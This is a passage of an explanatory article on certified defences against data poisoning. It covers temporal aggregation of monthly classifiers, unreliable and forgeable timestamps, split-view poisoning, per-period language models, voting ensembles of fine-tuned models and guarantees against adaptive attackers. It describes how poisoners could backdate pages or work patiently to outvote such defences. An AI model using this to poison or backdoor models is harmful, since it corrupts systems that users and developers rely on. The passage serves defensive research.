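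### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to sort each headline into one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. They used the first 36 months only for training. They then tested models trained on earlier data on each later month, using 91,329 test headlines in total.

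The baseline, a single classifier trained on the latest month, got 54.09% of headlines right. With 24 monthly classifiers, the researchers could guarantee correct answers for what they call a sizable share of headlines, relative to that baseline, against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly.

The evaluation included no attacks, because the guarantee follows from counting the votes of clean classifiers. Eleven months is close to the 12-month ceiling, so a headline with that much protection needed at least 12 of the 13 untouched classifiers to choose the right category.

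Such agreement is harder to get when the subject changes quickly. Training a classifier on the latest 12 months of data instead of only the latest month cut its accuracy on world news from 59% to about 26%, although it raised accuracy on travel from 52% to 62%. Most categories also appeared in only some of the months, and a classifier can't vote for a category missing from its training data. Temporal aggregation therefore probably protects least on new subjects, because the classifiers untouched by the attack are the oldest ones.

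### Dates that the attacker can write

HuffPost dated its own headlines, so an outside contributor couldn't backdate one. On the open web, the owner of a page usually writes its publication date. Suppose an attacker publishes 2,400 pages in one afternoon and dates 100 of them to each of the past 24 months. A collector who trusts those dates will train all 24 classifiers on poisoned pages, and the attack will appear to have lasted two years.

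Published dates are unreliable even when nobody is attacking. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) examined 7,553 web pages and found a publication time for 87.2% of them, but many had only a date. In *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of a missing period in a news database, 2.9% of the records had a publication time later than that of an archived copy of the page. Extraction errors or later changes to the page could explain these. According to *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013), many web servers deliberately reported modification dates newer than the true ones to persuade search engines to keep visiting.

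Timestamps on software code are also unreliable. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, records a date with each change, or commit. *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) points out that this date comes from the contributor's own computer. The study discarded commits dated after its data were collected, which removes those with future dates but not those that were backdated. Checkmarx, a software-security company, warns that attackers can forge commit details on the hosting site GitHub to make a new project look long established.

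Git also records the date a change was last applied. But *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) explains that rebasing, a routine operation, resets this date to the current time. A developer who wanted to divide code by month would do better to use the date a trusted server first received each commit.

#### Evidence from malware

The best evidence that attackers falsify dates comes from malicious software. Windows programs carry a timestamp that is supposed to show when they were compiled from source code into a runnable file. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) cites a public catalogue that lists more than a dozen named hacking groups and over forty malware families that altered timestamps. Their motives included hiding how long a campaign had run and making a new file look like an old part of the system.

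Raff and Kapoor then compared the compile dates of about 2.9 million programs with the dates an online scanning service first received them. Mismatched dates were about as common in harmless programs as in malicious ones. One innocent cause is that some developers replace the timestamp with a fixed marker so that building the same program twice gives an identical file. A defender therefore can't treat a wrong date as proof of an attack.

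They also tried to repair the dates with machine learning. Their models were good at spotting clearly implausible timestamps, but their estimates of when a file first appeared were off by a large part of the dataset's collection period. None of the methods could put the files in a useful chronological order. For now, a collector who needs reliable dates has to record them when the data arrive.

### What a first-seen date can guarantee

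The safer choice is the date a trusted collector first saw an example, though this date is often late. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated the age of pages in C4, a large web text collection, from the date the Internet Archive first indexed each address. The archive sometimes reached a page many months after its creation and had indexed only about 65% of the addresses. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses archive dates only as the latest possible publication date. For malware, Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work in which a security company saw a file 100 days before the scanning service did.

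A late timestamp does not weaken the earliness guarantee. If an attacker posts a page in January and the crawler finds it in June, the poison affects only the classifiers from June onwards.

The guarantee for duration is less safe. Suppose an attacker posts a thousand pages in one week and leaves them up, and a slow crawler finds some of them every month for a year. The poison from that week of work gets into 12 monthly classifiers. This breaks the second half of the assumption, because some examples have birth dates after the attacker stopped work. The developer could count the attack as lasting a year, but then a long duration would no longer mean that the attacker worked for a long time. Such delays are probably common, since Common Crawl fetched only about 12% of known addresses in each crawl in 2023.

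#### Old addresses with new content

The collector also has to date the content rather than its address. In split-view poisoning, a listed address keeps its original date while the image behind it changes, so an attacker who buys a domain today can poison entries from several years at once. Similarly, a new comment on a 2019 article gets too early a date if the collector dates the text by when it first saw the address.

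Dating each version of the content fixes this, because the altered version then gets a new date. But if someone downloads an entire list of links this month, every image will get this month's date, and temporal aggregation won't be able to divide the images by age. To keep the old dates, the user needs either a copy saved at the time or a cryptographic hash to show that the image is still the original.

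### Patient attackers

Wang and Feizi argue that earliness and duration reflect an attacker's effort better than the number of poisoned examples does. This is true of an attacker who has to keep submitting data and avoid detection for a year, but less true of a web attacker, who can put up a page and wait. The $60 price of the expired domains in an earlier example included a full year of registration.

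A defender needs about 2*T* monthly classifiers to guarantee anything against an attack that began *T* months ago. The Pravda network began publishing in about April 2022, so by October 2026 a defender would need roughly 108 classifiers, trained on nine years of data. Many would be poor at recognising recent subjects. Using one classifier per year would reduce the number to about ten, but a single day of poisoning could then corrupt the vote for a whole year.

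In the worst case, a patient attacker also needs very little data. If one poisoned example could flip a classifier, 13 examples in 13 different months would be enough to control a majority vote of 24 classifiers. HuffPost published about 2,700 headlines a month, so a single poisoned one would rarely flip a classifier, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

Temporal aggregation suits short attacks much better than long ones. Spammers made at least four large attempts on Gmail's filter within a few months, and Wikipedia's servers record the date of an edit timed to precede a snapshot. Slowing an attacker down has some value even without a guarantee, because it gives methods for detecting poison more data to work with, as Wang and Feizi note.

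### One language model per period

For the headlines, the developer needed few extra resources. All 24 classifiers shared RoBERTa, an existing language model that turns text into numbers, and each added only a small layer of its own. Old classifiers needed no retraining. However, the guarantee covers only the headlines, and poison in RoBERTa's own training data could affect all 24 votes.

To protect pretraining, a developer would have to train each model from scratch. This wouldn't necessarily take more computation in total, because each document would still go into only one model, but each model would train on much less text. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiments trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those equally among 24 models would give each about 11 billion tokens, enough for about 540 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The developer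 would also have to run all 24 small models, instead of one large one, for every answer.

*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this, though it doesn't study poisoning. The researchers wanted a model that wouldn't use information from after a given date. They pretrained six models of 480 million parameters each, one on each two-year slice of web text from 2013 to 2024, and combined their predictions. On eight standard tests, the combined system averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for one model trained on all 100 billion tokens.

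A drop of three percentage points seems tolerable. The researchers sorted documents by crawl date, which helps the defence because an attacker can't backdate a crawl. If the six models took a majority vote, the four older models could outvote the two newest whenever all four agreed, so an attack that began in 2021 or later couldn't change the result. This would protect against the Pravda network's first few years of activity. But the four older models would have no information about events after 2020, so the guarantee would fail on the recent events that such a network mostly writes about.

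*TiMoE* also averages the models' probabilities instead of taking a majority vote, and some versions use weights learned from data of all periods. One very confident poisoned model could influence this average more than it could with a single vote. Faro and colleagues don't claim a guarantee against poisoning.

#### Voting after pretraining

Dividing training data among separate models takes less compute when the models are only being fine-tuned. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The models then voted on the right software tool for each request. Training and setting up all 500 took under two hours on one graphics processor. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples,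 0.5% of the data, to change the result of the vote.

Running 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. In longer answers, one changed word can alter everything after it, so the strictest version of the method makes all the models vote on each token before any of them continues.

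Ghitu and Wicker limit the number of poisoned examples and don't use dates, but a developer could form the groups by month instead. User feedback looks like the best place to try this, because the company's own server records when each vote or rating arrives. With 24 monthly groups, an attacker who was active for two months would control 2 of the 24 models' votes, however many Sybil accounts they used. At 0.3 seconds per model, 24 models would take about 7 seconds in sequence.

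The results were weaker for feedback data, which records people's preferences between answers. With this data divided into 20 groups, basic voting could guarantee an answer's first token against nine poisoned examples for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Ruling out a particular harmful answer was easier, and that guarantee lasted for an average of 8 to 9 tokens against the same number of poisoned examples.

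The defence also helped where the proof no longer applied. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough that poisoned examples would almost certainly have reached all 20 groups, and voting still cut one attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

### Attackers who adapt to the model

Some systems update after every example, so they have no monthly dataset to set aside. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed a guarantee for this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They assume an attacker who sees the model's parameters at every step and uses them to choose the next poisoned example. They concede that such complete knowledge may seem unrealistic, but a guarantee against this attacker also covers less informed ones.

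At each step, the model receives the attacker's example with a fixed probability *ε* and an ordinary one otherwise, so the attacker can't choose when to act. This is similar to a large population of users in which a small share are hostile. The poisoned example must also stay within set limits, such as a maximum size.

The guarantee puts a ceiling on the model's average loss, a measure of its error, over an unlimited number of steps. To calculate it, the defender assigns a score *λ* to every possible state of the model. Over a long run, rises and falls in a bounded score cancel out, so the average loss can't exceed the worst single-step value of:

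loss now + expected change in *λ* at the next step

Any choice of *λ* gives a valid ceiling, and the defender looks for one that makes the ceiling low.

A running average shows how this works. Suppose ordinary inputs average 10, hostile ones can't exceed 50, and 5% of inputs are hostile. Let the loss be the current average *θ*, which moves a fraction *m* of the way towards each new input. If *λ* = *θ*/*m*, the expected change in *λ* is the expected input minus *θ*. Adding the loss, *θ*, leaves the expected input, which is at most 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12. The long-run average of *θ* therefore can't exceed 12 however the attacker reacts, though *θ* may be higher at particular moments.

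| | Wang and Feizi | Bose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's time | Limited | Unlimited |
| Amount of poison | Unlimited while the attack lasts | A fixed probability at each step |
| What the proof protects | Individual predictions | Average loss over the long run |

Bose and colleagues describe the attacker in the earlier work as static, because the threat model assumes the attacker poisons a finished dataset all at once. But the proof for temporal aggregation covers every possible set of poisoned examples within the time limit, so it still holds if the attacker watches the model and adapts during those months.

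The assumption of a fixed probability is weak for a public service, because an attacker can raise the hostile share of inputs when it is most useful by sending a burst of queries or waiting for a quiet hour. An operator could calculate the ceiling for the highest share it expects, but the image tests covered only hostile shares of 1% to 5%, while some attacks on adapting models assume that half the inputs are hostile.

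The attacks that Bose and colleagues tried on simple image-sorting tasks always did less damage than the calculated ceiling. The researchers also used the ceiling to choose safer settings, such as how much the model changes after each example. With poorly chosen settings, a model that learned to score chatbot answers was much more vulnerable. All of these models were linear, meaning they add up weighted features of the input, and the researchers leave deep neural networks to future work. Another kind of guarantee comes from adding random changes to the training data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that existing guarantees of this kind are limited to simple schemes, and proposes a framework that can handle more complicated ones.
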